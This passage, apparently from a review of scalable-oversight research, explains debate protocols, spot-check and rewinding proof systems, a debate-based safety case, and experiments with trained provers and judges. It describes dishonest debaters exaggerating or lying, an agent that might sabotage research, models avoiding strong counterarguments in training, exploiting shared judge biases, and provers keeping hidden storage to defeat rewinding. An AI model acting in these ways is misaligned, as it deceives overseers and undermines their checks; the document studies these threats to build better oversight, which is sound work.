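4. Otherwise, Bob picks one subclaim at random, with odds he calculates from the combining rule and Alice's answers. Alice has to defend her answer to it in the same way.
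5. After *d* levels, a person judges the last subclaim. Alice wins if her answer was right.

Li and colleagues give an example in which Alice says that two thirds of published papers support a claim when in fact most do not. She must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers (the difference between two thirds and one half), which is at least a quarter of those she listed as supporting the claim. If Bob checked eight random papers from her list, he would catch an error about 90% of the time, even if he had no idea which ones she got wrong.

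Now suppose Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim. A single error among those 50 would overturn the majority, so Bob would have to check them all to be sure of the conclusion. Under the new rules, he can instead show that the argument is too sensitive to errors, and Alice loses even if she was right about every paper. A judge can verify this objection without reading any of the papers, because it depends only on the combining rule and Alice's answers.

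Alice has to commit to her answers at each level before Bob picks one, but she doesn't have to fix the rest of the tree in advance. In a PCP, a prover who could adapt its answers to the verifier's queries would always pass. In debate, each subclaim is true or false regardless of what Alice says later, so if Bob picks one she answered wrongly, she has to defend a false answer at the next level too.

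### Fractional block sensitivity

The limit in step 3 applies to a quantity called fractional block sensitivity. A sensitive block is a set of answers that would change the conclusion if someone reversed all of them. With 66 of 99 papers in favor, any 17 of the 66 form a sensitive block. To calculate the sensitivity, give each sensitive block *B* a weight *w*(*B*), so that the blocks containing any particular answer have a total weight of at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity, *ρ*, is the largest total weight that all the blocks can have:

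*ρ* = max Σ *w*(*B*), where *w*(*B*) ≥ 0 and, for each answer *i*, Σ *w*(*B*) ≤ 1 over the blocks *B* that contain *i*.

This is a linear program, meaning that both the total and the limits are sums of the unknown weights multiplied by constants. Its optimal value is the same *ρ* as in the definition of stability. A dishonest estimator can cast doubt on a true conclusion, without being off by more than *ε* on any subclaim, by reversing each block *B* with probability *ε* · *w*(*B*). Each answer is then wrong with probability at most *ε*, and the conclusion is wrong with probability *ρε*.

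Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same solution. In this one, the weights belong to the answers instead of the blocks:

*ρ* = min Σ *t*(*i*), where *t*(*i*) ≥ 0 and, for each sensitive block *B*, Σ *t*(*i*) ≥ 1 over the answers *i* in *B*.

Bob picks answer *i* with probability proportional to its weight, *t*(*i*)/*ρ*. If Alice's conclusion is false, her wrong answers form a sensitive block, because correcting them would also correct the conclusion. The weights in that block add up to at least 1, so Bob picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/*ρ*.

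Bob sometimes does better by checking some subclaims more often than others. Suppose a conclusion holds if the data are genuine and at least two of three analyses show an effect, and Alice says that all four subclaims are true. One error about the data would overturn the conclusion, as would two errors about the analyses. The best weights are 1 for the data and 1/2 for each analysis, so *ρ* is 2.5. Bob therefore checks the data 40% of the time and each analysis 20% of the time. If the conclusion is false, he has at least a 40% chance of checking a subclaim that Alice got wrong. If he checked all four equally often and only the claim about the data were wrong, his chance would be 25%.

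Bob can work out the odds by symmetry if the combining rule is a majority vote. With an arbitrary rule on *q* subclaims, the program may have nearly 2^*q* constraints, so the calculation is easy only if *q* is small or the rule is simple.

Fractional block sensitivity comes from query complexity, the study of how many bits of its input an algorithm must read. The dual program is essentially Scott Aaronson's 2008 measure of how many bits a randomized verifier must read to check an untrusted proof. Bob's best move in this debate is therefore a random spot check with well-chosen probabilities.

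### How the chances multiply

If Alice's first answer is false, Bob picks another false answer at each level with probability at least 1/*ρ*, so after *d* levels he catches her with probability at least 1/*ρ*^*d*. The table gives *ρ* for several arguments about 99 papers, and *ρ*³ for a tree with three levels of the same kind.

| Alice's argument | Fewest errors that would overturn it | *ρ* | *ρ*³ |
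|---|---|---|---|
| Most papers must support the claim, and all 99 do | 50 | 1.98 | 8 |
| Most must support it, and 66 do | 17 | 3.88 | 59 |
| Most must support it, and 50 do | 1 | 50 | 125,000 |
| All must support it, and all 99 do | 1 | 99 | 970,299 |

If each claim splits into *q* = 99 subclaims over three levels, the tree has *q*³ = 970,299 leaves. If the limit on *ρ* is 4, a single debate catches a false answer with probability at least 1/64, however Alice plays. Over 147 debates, with one human judgment each, the chance of catching her at least once is at least 90%. An honest Alice wins every debate, so repetition doesn't hurt her.

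When every claim in a tree needs all its parts, *ρ* equals *q*, and Bob does no better than someone who checks a random leaf. He may have no advantage in a robust tree either. In the earlier example with ten levels of three-way majorities, a saboteur had to corrupt at least 1.7% of the leaves. If Alice says that all the subclaims are true, *ρ* is 1.5 at each level, and 1/1.5¹⁰ is also 1.7%. But in the debate, nobody has to write out the whole tree, because Alice expands only one path, and the sensitivity check ensures that a false conclusion would require enough errors for random picks to find one.

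### A guarantee for each question

The new protocol gives stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. If Alice can present a stable tree for the correct answer and knows the answers to its subclaims, she wins by being honest, whatever Bob does. If her answer is wrong, an honest Bob catches her with probability at least 1/*ρ*^*d*, whatever she does. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy for both, so neither has to predict the other's strategy to play well. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable than it would be with a Stackelberg equilibrium.

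The guarantee also holds for each question separately, which rules out a model that is right about most questions but reliably gets away with lying about a few. The new protocol requires less knowledge from Bob, who only has to understand how the subclaims combine. In prover-estimator debate, he has to know roughly what Alice knows, or she could exploit gaps in his knowledge, as Irving explained in the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post.

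However, honesty may not be the best strategy if the correct answer has no stable argument. Suppose exactly 50 of 99 papers support a claim and the limit on *ρ* is 4. If Alice reports this honestly, she loses immediately, because she has to claim at least 66 supporting papers to pass the sensitivity check. If she claims 66, Bob picks one of her 16 false answers only 24% of the time, so in a single debate she does better by exaggerating. Repeating the debate would expose her, but it would also expose her if she exaggerated in the other direction, so the judge would have no answer.

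### What no checker can improve on

Li and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. A special case is the minimum of 820 queries for a tree whose 1,024 leaves must all be true. As in that case, an honest Bob and the judge see the whole tree but need a separate human judgment to check each leaf. They may also question Alice as much as they like.

Suppose every split in the tree has a fractional block sensitivity of at least *ρ*, and Bob and the judge ask for *m* judgments in total. However they choose the leaves, some set of leaves would reverse the conclusion if its answers changed, and they look at that set with probability at most *m*/*ρ*^*d*. If they miss it, they see the same answers whether the conclusion is true or false. To be right at least 90% of the time in both cases, they need at least 0.8 · *ρ*^*d* judgments. With *ρ*^*d* = 64, that is 52 judgments, compared with 147 in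 the protocol. The protocol is within a small factor of the best possible for every such tree, not only the hardest ones.

The bound also counts Bob's queries, so this result is consistent with doubly-efficient debate, where the judge needs only one human judgment but Bob might have to work through all 970,299 leaves to find the error.

The bound depends on treating human judgment as an oracle, so a better protocol would have to use some knowledge of how people judge. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone can adapt the algebraic methods behind IP = PSPACE to do this. They also suggest looking for protocols that exploit limits on Alice's computing power, since their bound lets her use any strategy.

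### Do important arguments survive small errors?

Barnes objected in 2025 that the stability condition excludes every argument in which errors can accumulate, including proofs that need every step to be correct. She did not think prover-estimator debate solved the examples from her original post on obfuscated arguments. Irving agreed that the result shouldn't greatly change anyone's view of how serious the problem is for methods that split questions into parts.

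The October protocol has the same limitation. For the contract whose 1,000 clauses must all be sound, *ρ* is 1,000. Under a limit of 4, an honest Alice could never defend a good contract, and if the limit were raised to 1,000, Bob would have to guess among the clauses.

Li and colleagues reply that people should be very suspicious of an argument that relies on many fuzzy human judgments and fails if one of them is wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* makes a similar point about meta-analyses, in which researchers often leave out each study in turn to see whether the conclusion changes. This reply is convincing for questions where evidence accumulates, but less so for contracts, computer security or bridge designs, where a single flaw can be decisive no matter how carefully someone builds the argument.

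One possible remedy is to support each human judgment with many independent pieces of evidence and take a majority vote. Brown-Cohen and Irving report a proof that this makes an argument stable under the 2025 definition. But safety would then also depend on the evidence being independent, which the protocol doesn't check. If the evidence isn't independent, the vote may be wrong even when the debate works as intended.

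The remedy also doesn't make the contract robust in the sense the October protocol requires. Even if every clause gets ten reviews, all ten could be wrong for a single bad clause, and a random pick would land on that clause only once in 1,000 tries.

Algebra could add redundancy to any argument, much as it does in a PCP. Irving pointed out that this is why the theorem requires Alice to know the answers to her subclaims. Otherwise, she could always translate her argument into algebraic subclaims that look like a lot of independent evidence.

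UK AISI expects most practical computations to have at least one unstable point. For example, Alice may first have to spell out what a vague question means, and a mistake there would undermine all her later evidence. The theorems for prover-estimator debate treat these points as known to everyone, including Bob, which UK AISI considers unrealistic for debates in ordinary language. It hopes that preventing deliberate mistakes will require less stability than preventing all mistakes.

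### Stability in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might try to sabotage it. They wrote it with prover-estimator debate in mind.

In their safety case sketch, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary process that expands every branch of an argument and asks simulated human judges about all of them. This process would take too much computation to run, but debate is supposed to reach nearly the same answers with far less. Because training would reach only an approximate equilibrium, some probabilities would be slightly off. The safety case therefore depends on the claim that small shifts in probability wouldn't change the outcome. Buhl and colleagues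 do not yet know how to support this claim and leave its evidence blank. They expect a question without a stable argument to produce no answer, which would make the system less useful but not less safe.

The sketch depends on three other assumptions:

- **Exploration:** During training, the models must try the strategies that would earn them high rewards. A model might avoid a strong counterargument so that training doesn't reinforce it.
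- **Human input:** The judges' mistakes must not be systematic. Random mistakes should average out over training, but a bias that all judges share would teach the models to exploit it.
- **Low stakes:** A small number of wrong answers must not be able to cause great harm. In the sketch, the agent works in an offline data center for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a research paper. The company uses the paper only if several separate debates all find it sound, and it continues to train the agent throughout.

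Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument of this kind. The October protocol could strengthen one part of the argument by replacing a guarantee about the average question with a guarantee about each question that has a stable argument, but the assumptions about exploration, human input and low stakes would remain.

Ambiguity would also remain a problem. Buhl and colleagues warn that a debater could define the same term differently in different subclaims, as the dishonest debater did with "the iceberg" in OpenAI's experiments. Cross-examination addresses this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it, and UK AISI lists combining the two as an open problem.

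## One prover, spot checks and rewinding

Debate's guarantees depend on an opponent who argues for the truth and is about as capable as the liar. Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi drop this opponent in *How to Avoid Debate* (ICML 2026). They are especially concerned about the assumption that one model is truthful, because training may not give a model a reason to be.

A verifier with a single prover cannot efficiently check every computation that relies on human judgment, since changing one judgment may reverse the result. Chen, Kalai and Xi therefore study computations in which a few wrong judgments do not change the result.

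### Why a false output needs many wrong answers

Suppose a program asks a person whether the repair in each of 10,000 maintenance reports was on time, and outputs "yes" if more than half were. The person would answer yes for 6,000 of them. A prover who wants the program to output "no" must report at most 5,000 yes answers, so at least 1,000 of its answers must be wrong. Each random check then has at least a 10% chance of finding a wrong answer.

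A computation is *ε*-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction *ε* of the oracle's answers are wrong. So if the output is false, more than a fraction *ε* of the answers must be wrong. By the formula for random audits, 1/*ε* checks find a wrong answer at least 63% of the time and 3/*ε* checks at least 95% of the time, even if the computation uses a billion answers.

The definition also covers programs whose later questions depend on earlier answers. An answer counts as wrong only if it is wrong for the question the program asks at that point, given the answers so far. For example, a program might first ask which country's law governs a contract and use the answer to choose all its other questions. If the first answer is wrong and the person would agree with all the later ones, the list contains only one error. A program whose output depends on that first answer is therefore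 not robust, no matter how many questions follow.

Chen, Kalai and Xi consider robustness a natural requirement for human judgment. People make mistakes, so an output that a few mistakes could change would mean little. They suggest adding redundancy by rephrasing a question or taking the majority answer from several people. Like stable arguments in debate, this redundancy doesn't help with a contract whose 1,000 clauses must all be sound, because a prover can hide one bad clause by misreporting only the answers about that clause.

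Li and colleagues note that an *ε*-robust computation has a fractional block sensitivity of at most about 1/*ε*, which makes it 1/*ε*-stable in the sense of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Robustness corresponds to checking every answer equally often, but with the unequal odds Bob uses in their debate protocol, fewer checks can be enough to find an error.

### The simplest version

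If human judgment is the only scarce resource, robustness already allows a very simple protocol:

1. The prover writes down an answer for every question the program would put to the person.
2. The verifier runs the program with these answers and checks that it produces the claimed output.
3. The verifier picks a few of the questions at random, puts them to the person and compares the answers.

The list is a static certificate, and robustness replaces a PCP's redundant encoding. But the verifier must receive the whole list and run the whole program. The protocols in *How to Avoid Debate* are meant to avoid this work as well.

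Even an honest model could fail the third step, because it has to predict what the person would say. If 1% of its predictions were wrong, 200 random checks would find at least one mismatch 87% of the time. The published protocols reject after a single mismatch. A verifier that tolerated some mismatches would need more checks to tell an honest model from a dishonest one.

### When later questions depend on earlier answers

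A verifier that doesn't run the program can use an interactive proof of proximity, in which it reads only a few entries of a long input and only has to reject inputs that are far from every valid one. Here the input is the record of all the questions and answers. If the claimed output is false, the true record differs in more than a fraction *ε* of its entries from every record that would produce that output, so the proof fails on the true record.

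The verifier doesn't have the true record, so it has to ask the prover for the entries it wants to read. It can check each answer by asking the person the question, but it also has to know that the program really asks that question. If all the questions are known in advance, the prover can prove that it does with an ordinary interactive proof, because working them out requires no human judgment.

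Programs that choose questions based on earlier answers are harder to check. Suppose a program asks a person to rate 1,000 reports, then to compare the two with the highest ratings. To check that the program asks about the right pair, the verifier needs a second proof of proximity, about the ratings. That proof guarantees only that some list of ratings close to the true one leads to this pair. Changing a few ratings can put different reports at the top, so many pairs would pass the check. The choice of pair isn't robust to such changes, even if the final output is. A dishonest prover could wait to hear what the verifier wants to read, then choose the errors that suit it best.

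### Checksums

Chen, Kalai and Xi solve this by having the prover send a checksum of each level of the record at the start. Every later proof must also show that the record matches these checksums. Among the records close to the correct one, only one matches the checksums, so the prover cannot choose its errors later.

If a record may contain at most one error, two sums are enough. The first adds up all the entries, and the second multiplies each entry by its position before adding. Suppose the correct record is 1, 0, 1, 1. A dishonest prover might want to keep two altered versions in reserve:

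| Record | Sum of entries | Sum weighted by position |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1, 1 (correct) | 3 | 8 |
| **0**, 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 7 |
| 1, 0, **0**, 1 | 2 | 5 |

The altered versions have the same plain sum but different weighted sums, so the prover has to choose one of them before the questions start. Any two versions with at most one error each differ in at least one of the two sums. In general, a checksum that allows for *r* errors needs about 2*r* numbers. For a level with a million judgments and *ε* = 1%, the checksum has to allow for 10,000 errors, so the prover sends about 20,000 numbers.

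### Hash trees

A hash tree needs much less communication. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short code in such a way that nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same code. The prover hashes every entry of the record, then repeatedly hashes the codes in pairs until only one, called the root, remains. To reveal an entry later, the prover sends it along with the codes next to its path up the tree, so that the verifier can recalculate the root. For a million entries, that takes 20 codes. The prover could reveal two different entries at the same position only if it had found two texts with the same code.

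1. The prover runs the program, builds a hash tree over the record and sends the root.
2. The prover shows that it knows a record that matches the root and leads to the claimed output. For this it uses a 1992 protocol by Joe Kilian, in which a prover commits to a PCP with a hash tree and reveals only the bits the verifier asks for.
3. The verifier picks 2/*ε* random positions, and the prover reveals those entries.
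4. The verifier puts the revealed questions to the person and rejects if any answer differs.

In the second step, it matters that the prover knows the record. Hashing compresses the record, so many records have the same root, and proving that a suitable one exists would mean little. Kilian's protocol guarantees that someone who could restart the prover from an earlier point could extract the record from it.

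If more than a fraction *ε* of the answers are wrong, 2/*ε* random checks miss all of them with probability at most 13.5%. For *ε* = 1%, this takes 200 human judgments. Chen, Kalai and Xi state a soundness error of 1/2 for the whole protocol, which is well above 13.5%.

### What the protocols cost

The checksum protocols have statistical soundness, meaning they work against provers with any amount of computing power. The hash tree has only computational soundness, because a prover with unlimited computing power could find different texts with matching codes and decide later which to reveal.

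The table below compares resource use, omitting constant and logarithmic factors and the length of the questions. The computation requires *ℓ* judgments in *d* levels, where each level may depend on answers from earlier ones. Its input has length *n*, and its circuit of logic gates has depth *D*. The checksum protocols have a soundness error of 2⁻*ᵟ*, where the verifier chooses *δ*.

| Setting | Soundness against | Oracle queries | Verifier's time | Rounds |
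|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, questions known in advance | Any prover | *δ*/*ε* | *δ*(*εℓD* + 1/*ε* + *n*) | *D* |
| Robust, questions depend on earlier answers, with checksums | Any prover | *δd*/*ε* | *δd*(*εℓD* + 1/*ε* + *n*) | *dD* |
| Robust, with a hash tree | Limited provers | 1/*ε* | 1/*ε* + *n* | Constant |
| Low-degree oracle | Limited provers | 1 | *n* | log *n* |

The term *εℓD* can cancel much of the benefit of statistical soundness. With a million judgments, *ε* = 1% and a depth of 100, it comes to a million steps. The verifier can reduce the term by treating the computation as less robust than it is. Setting *ε* to 0.01% cuts it to 10,000 steps but requires about a hundred times as many human judgments.

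The protocol in the last row doesn't require robustness. The prover commits to a polynomial *G* that lists the questions and a polynomial *F* that lists the answers. The verifier picks a random point *u*, asks the prover for *G*(*u*) and *F*(*u*), and queries the oracle once to check that its answer to *G*(*u*) is *F*(*u*). If even one listed answer is wrong, this check fails at almost every point. But the oracle has to be a low-degree polynomial, which human judgment presumably isn't.

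### Signed answers

*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) describes another protocol that needs neither an opponent nor robustness. The oracle attaches to each answer a digital signature that anyone can check but only the signer can produce. The prover then shows that it has a complete record of the computation in which every answer carries a valid signature. The verifier doesn't have to query the oracle, and the prover can keep the record secret. The protocol still relies on cryptography and on a signer who signs only genuine answers.

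This method could handle the contract with 1,000 clauses, since the prover can't include a false approval without forging a signature. But a lawyer would have to judge and sign every clause, so the method would save no human work. It is better suited to laboratory measurements or a database, where many parties may want to check a result without repeating the queries.

### Restoring the model before each question

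*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Ziyi Guan, Kalai, Ron Rothblum and Xi, October 2026) replaces commitments with a practical advantage that people have over AI models. Whoever runs a model can save its state, ask a question, then restore that state and ask another question, and the model will have no memory of the first. OpenAI's cross-examination rule uses the same idea to question saved copies of a debater, but the paper's method has no opponent.

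For example, suppose a model falsely claims to have split three people into two teams so that every pair is on different teams. If the verifier asks for one person's team, restores the model to its earlier state and then asks for another's, the model cannot adjust its second answer to fit the first. Its answers for the three people are therefore a fixed assignment, which must put at least two of them on the same team. A verifier who picks a random pair catches the lie at least a third of the time.

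In a rewindable interactive proof, the verifier may restore the prover to any earlier point in the conversation, so the prover's reply can depend only on the messages up to that point and the current question. If the prover uses random numbers, the saved state must include them. A list of the prover's replies to every possible question at that point would be a static proof, even if the prover never wrote one.

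Guan and colleagues apply this to interactive oracle proofs, which combine PCPs with interaction. In each round, the prover writes a long string, and the verifier reads a few positions in it and sends a message. The prover's next string may depend on that message. A PCP is the special case with a single string. In the rewindable version, the prover does not send the strings. When the verifier wants to read a position, it rewinds the prover to the moment just after it finished that string and asks for that position alone. The soundness error is the same as if the prover had sent every string in full.

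### The protocol for robust computations

1. The prover runs the program and records every intermediate value, including the oracle's answers. It encodes this record redundantly, much as in a PCP.
2. The verifier uses an interactive oracle proof to check that the string is close to the encoding of a valid record with the claimed output. At this stage, the proof takes the oracle's answers as given.
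3. The verifier picks about 1.8/*ε* of the oracle calls at random. With the prover's help, it recovers the question and answer for each from the encoding.
4. The verifier puts these questions to the oracle and accepts only if all the answers match.

A false claim can be accepted in three ways. The first string may not be close to a valid encoding, which the verifier misses with probability at most 1/12. The prover may mislead the verifier while the verifier recovers the entries, which also succeeds with probability at most 1/12. Or the random sample may contain no wrong answers, which happens with probability at most 1/6. The soundness error is therefore at most 1/3. If the verifier repeats the protocol 13 times, restoring the prover to its initial state before each run, the error falls below one in a million.

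The verifier reads the program once in advance and can then check it on any number of inputs. The time for each check grows with the length of the input and output and with 1/*ε*, but only logarithmically with the program's size. The prover's time is proportional to the program's size. The number of oracle queries doesn't depend on how many levels of questions there are, because one encoding fixes the whole record at once.

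This soundness guarantee holds even against provers with unlimited computing power and requires no cryptography. Guan and colleagues consider this important because AI is putting cryptographic assumptions under growing scrutiny. They cite AI's results on the exponential-time hypothesis and, assuming those results, a faster attack on elliptic-curve cryptography.

A single rewindable prover can also replace the provers in any proof system that questions several who cannot communicate. The soundness error stays the same, because the verifier can reset the prover before it plays each part. Two separated provers can imitate a rewindable one, but much less reliably. One answers all the questions, and the other answers one of them, chosen at random, so that the verifier can compare their answers. If the original proof asks 100 questions and has a soundness error of 1/3, the two-prover version's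 error is guaranteed only to be at most about 99.3%.

### An experiment with up to 67 million oracle calls

To measure the resources required, Guan and colleagues trained a classifier like the judge in the 2018 MNIST debate experiment. It served as the oracle and guessed a handwritten digit from six of an image's pixels. Each program gave the classifier many random selections of pixels from one image and reported whether more than half of the guesses were a particular digit.

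The researchers used 50 images and from 2⁸ to 2²⁶ selections, or 256 to about 67 million oracle calls. They ran the protocol once for each image at each size, with a soundness error of 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. The table shows medians, with times as multiples of the time taken to run the program directly.

| Oracle calls in the program | Verifier's oracle queries | Verifier's time | Prover's time |
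|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁸ (256) | 76 | 6,976 × | 4,809 × |
| 2¹⁴ (about 16,000) | 75 | 172 × | 237 × |
| 2²⁰ (about 1 million) | 76 | 3.97 × | 64.8 × |
| 2²² (about 4 million) | 76 | 1.17 × | 60.9 × |
| 2²⁴ (about 17 million) | 78 | 0.39 × | 59.2 × |
| 2²⁶ (about 67 million) | 80 | 0.12 × | 58.8 × |

Across all sizes, the median number of queries stayed between 74 and 80, because the programs' robustness hardly changed. The median *ε* was between 0.30 and 0.32, which means that about 80% of the guesses for a typical image were right. The verifier chose enough checks that its probability of missing every wrong answer was at most 2⁻⁴¹. That takes 77 checks when *ε* = 0.31 and about 2,800 when *ε* = 0.01.

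The verifier became faster than direct evaluation at around seven million oracle calls. At the largest size, it took 1.9 milliseconds, compared with 15.5 milliseconds to run the program directly and about 0.9 seconds for the prover. These times understate the possible savings because the experiment used precomputed classifier guesses, which made each oracle call a quick lookup. If every call required a person or a large model, the verifier would be faster than direct evaluation on much smaller programs.

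However, the task didn't need a prover, because a verifier could have estimated the majority by sampling about as many guesses, as Guan and colleagues point out. The protocol is useful for programs that process the answers further or use them to choose later questions, but the experiment tested no such programs. The researchers also selected images for which the program with 256 oracle calls gave the right digit and had an *ε* of at least 1/8, so the results don't show how often real tasks are robust.

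A second experiment tested whether rewinding takes less computation than cryptography. Guan and colleagues made a rewindable version of Flock, a fast proof system that commits to its strings with hash trees. On computations without an oracle, their prover was 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast as the original. It didn't have to hash its strings, and it could leave part of the encoding unfinished until the verifier asked for a particular place. The rewindable version also needed a smaller security margin, because its prover gets only one attempt per run, under the verifier's control. Flock's prover sends a finished proof without waiting for questions, so a cheating prover could retry in private until an attempt worked.

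### Where the guarantees stop

Rewinding works only if it erases everything the prover could use to remember earlier questions. A model that can write to a file or send messages to another copy could keep a record of its answers. In the team example, it could record that it had put the first person on team 0, then use that record to put the second person on team 1. Guan and colleagues stress that soundness fails if the prover has any storage that the verifier doesn't restore. That could be a serious restriction for AI agents, which often work with files, web services and other agents. Guan and colleagues also don't count the work of restoring the model, which means copying its state before every question.

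All the protocols in both papers, except the one for low-degree oracles, also assume without checking that the computation is robust. The researchers could calculate *ε* exactly for a majority vote, but *ε* may be hard to determine for a long program whose questions depend on earlier answers. If the verifier overestimates *ε*, the prover may be able to produce a false output with too few wrong answers for the checks to find reliably. In the debate protocol by Li and colleagues, by contrast, Bob checks the sensitivity of each step, and Alice loses if it is too high.

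Finally, the verifier needs an explicit program. Li and colleagues point out that their protocol lets Alice decide during the debate how to split a claim, while the single-prover protocol by Chen, Kalai and Xi requires a circuit that is fixed at the start. An honest prover also has to run the whole program, which rules out argument trees with 2¹⁰⁰ leaves. People often want an AI model to do a task because nobody knows how to write down the steps. Chen, Kalai and Xi list such tasks as an open problem, along with the question of which realistic oversight tasks are robust.

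## Experiments with trained provers and verifiers

Proof systems guarantee what the right verifier can achieve, but an AI developer has to train models to play each role. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) compared four sets of rules, using the same models, data and training method for each.

| Protocol | What happens before the verifier decides | Class with ideal play |
|---|---|---|
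| One message | One prover sends a single message | NP |
| Dialogue | The verifier questions one prover | PSPACE |
| Debate | Two provers argue for opposite verdicts | PSPACE |
| Two separated provers | The verifier questions two provers who want the same verdict but cannot communicate | NEXP |

The verifier learns what to ask from examples with known answers, without being told how to check a claim. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that a trained dialogue is a valid proof system exactly when it is close to a Stackelberg equilibrium in which the verifier leads and minimizes its error on the worst possible input. However, their experiments used simpler training methods that reward average performance.

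### Matching two networks

In the first task, the verifier had to decide whether two graphs of 7 to 11 nodes were the same apart from their labels. The dataset contained 10,000 pairs, half of them matching. The verifier's neural network had two layers, which limited what it could do alone, while the prover's had five.

After ten training runs per protocol, verifiers in the dialogue classified almost every pair correctly, while the other three protocols brought no improvement. In the dialogue, the verifier can use a simple test, picking a random dot in one network and asking for the corresponding dot in the other. Hammond and Adam-Day think this test is harder to learn with two provers, and it is impossible if the verifier cannot ask anything.

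The result is weak evidence against written proofs. A list matching each dot in one network to a dot in the other would prove that the two networks match, and it would have at most 11 entries. But each message in the experiment could name only one pair of dots, so the prover could not send the list.

### Finding planted bugs

The second task was to decide whether a Python program met its specification. Hammond and Adam-Day took 4,877 programming problems with correct solutions and used GPT-4o-mini to insert a subtle bug into a copy of each solution. The median bug changed seven characters. GPT-4o served as the provers and GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. In each of eight rounds, they trained each model on the conversations in which it had earned a reward. They tested the models on a tenth of the problems.

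Every protocol was modestly more accurate than a verifier trained alone. The dialogue and the two separated provers gained the most, about 11%. Hammond and Adam-Day chart each protocol's accuracy but don't print the individual figures.

Debate did worse partly because its verifier learned to reject almost everything. One debater only had to argue that some line contained a bug, while the other had to defend every line. The training method strengthened this tendency by discarding conversations in which the verifier was wrong, so a verifier that rarely accepted was trained on few correct acceptances. The researchers then replaced some of the verifier's guesses with the true verdicts during training. This made the verifier much more accurate on its own but had little effect on the average accuracy of the four protocols, so part of the protocols' original advantage over the verifier alone probably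 came from the training method.

Hammond and Adam-Day also tried to measure the worst case by running each test item ten times and counting the items the verifier got wrong every time. Most protocols had far fewer of these than the verifier alone. The two separated provers did best at first, and debate did particularly well after the change in training. But the measure is lenient. If a prover fools the verifier on some program 90% of the time, it will succeed in all ten runs only about 35% of the time, so the measure would usually miss that program. It also covers only the provers that this training produced. The researchers warn that their methods do not guarantee safety.

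### What a single critique adds

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps a weaker model judge an answer it can see in full. One model proposed a solution and argued for it. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which first decided whether it agreed with the solution and then argued for its view. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2.

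The researchers measured macro-F1, which averages a judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions. They also reviewed samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often a judge had worked through the problem itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from the critic, in points | Judge did its own check, without and with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99%, 98% |
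| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

With a simpler prompt, the first gain shrank to 7.3 points. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarized the critic's opinion.

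Macro-F1 can exaggerate such gains. Suppose half the solutions are correct and a judge guesses at random. Its macro-F1 is about 0.40 if it accepts 90% of them and 0.50 if it accepts 50%, although it is no better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones. A critic could therefore raise the score just by making the judge reject more solutions. That doesn't seem to explain these results, because the judges in the successful pairs accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often without rejecting many more correct ones.

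Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, a single well-informed objection, rather than from the repeated narrowing that gives debate its power in theory. When Elasky and colleagues removed the later speeches, the judges in the successful pairs reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. Because the critic was free to agree and nobody had trained it to win, the experiment provides little evidence about a critic that tries to mislead the judge.

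The experiment also had no condition in which the judge checked random steps. It shows that a good critic is better than no critic, but doesn't measure how much better it is than a random audit.

### Debates with human judges

Debate research in 2023 and 2024 mostly used questions about a short story that the judge couldn't read. Julian Michael recounts in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that judges did better when two debaters quoted from the story than when a single consultant argued for an answer. In the same setting, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that training the debaters made judges more accurate. But the debaters may help mainly by supplying information the judge lacks, and results were weaker when the judge could see everything.

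*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known scientific and technological topics instead, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Across five experiments, 507 people chose between two statements, read an exchange and chose again. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words.

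| Judge | Exchange | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | One consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

The gains for people and GPT-5.2 in debate were statistically significant, and the other two changes were not. The human gain is less impressive than it looks, because people did worse than chance before the debate, and guessing at random afterwards would have raised their accuracy to 50%. Their final accuracy of 57.6% is also far below the 90% that OpenAI had wanted from its human debates. Weighted voting by several people did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no form of group decision significantly helped the model judges.

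Carro and colleagues also let groups of identical model judges discuss a debate. Judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, even when the judges with the right answer had been more confident. This pattern reversed when the groups mixed different models.

### Training debaters against a weaker judge

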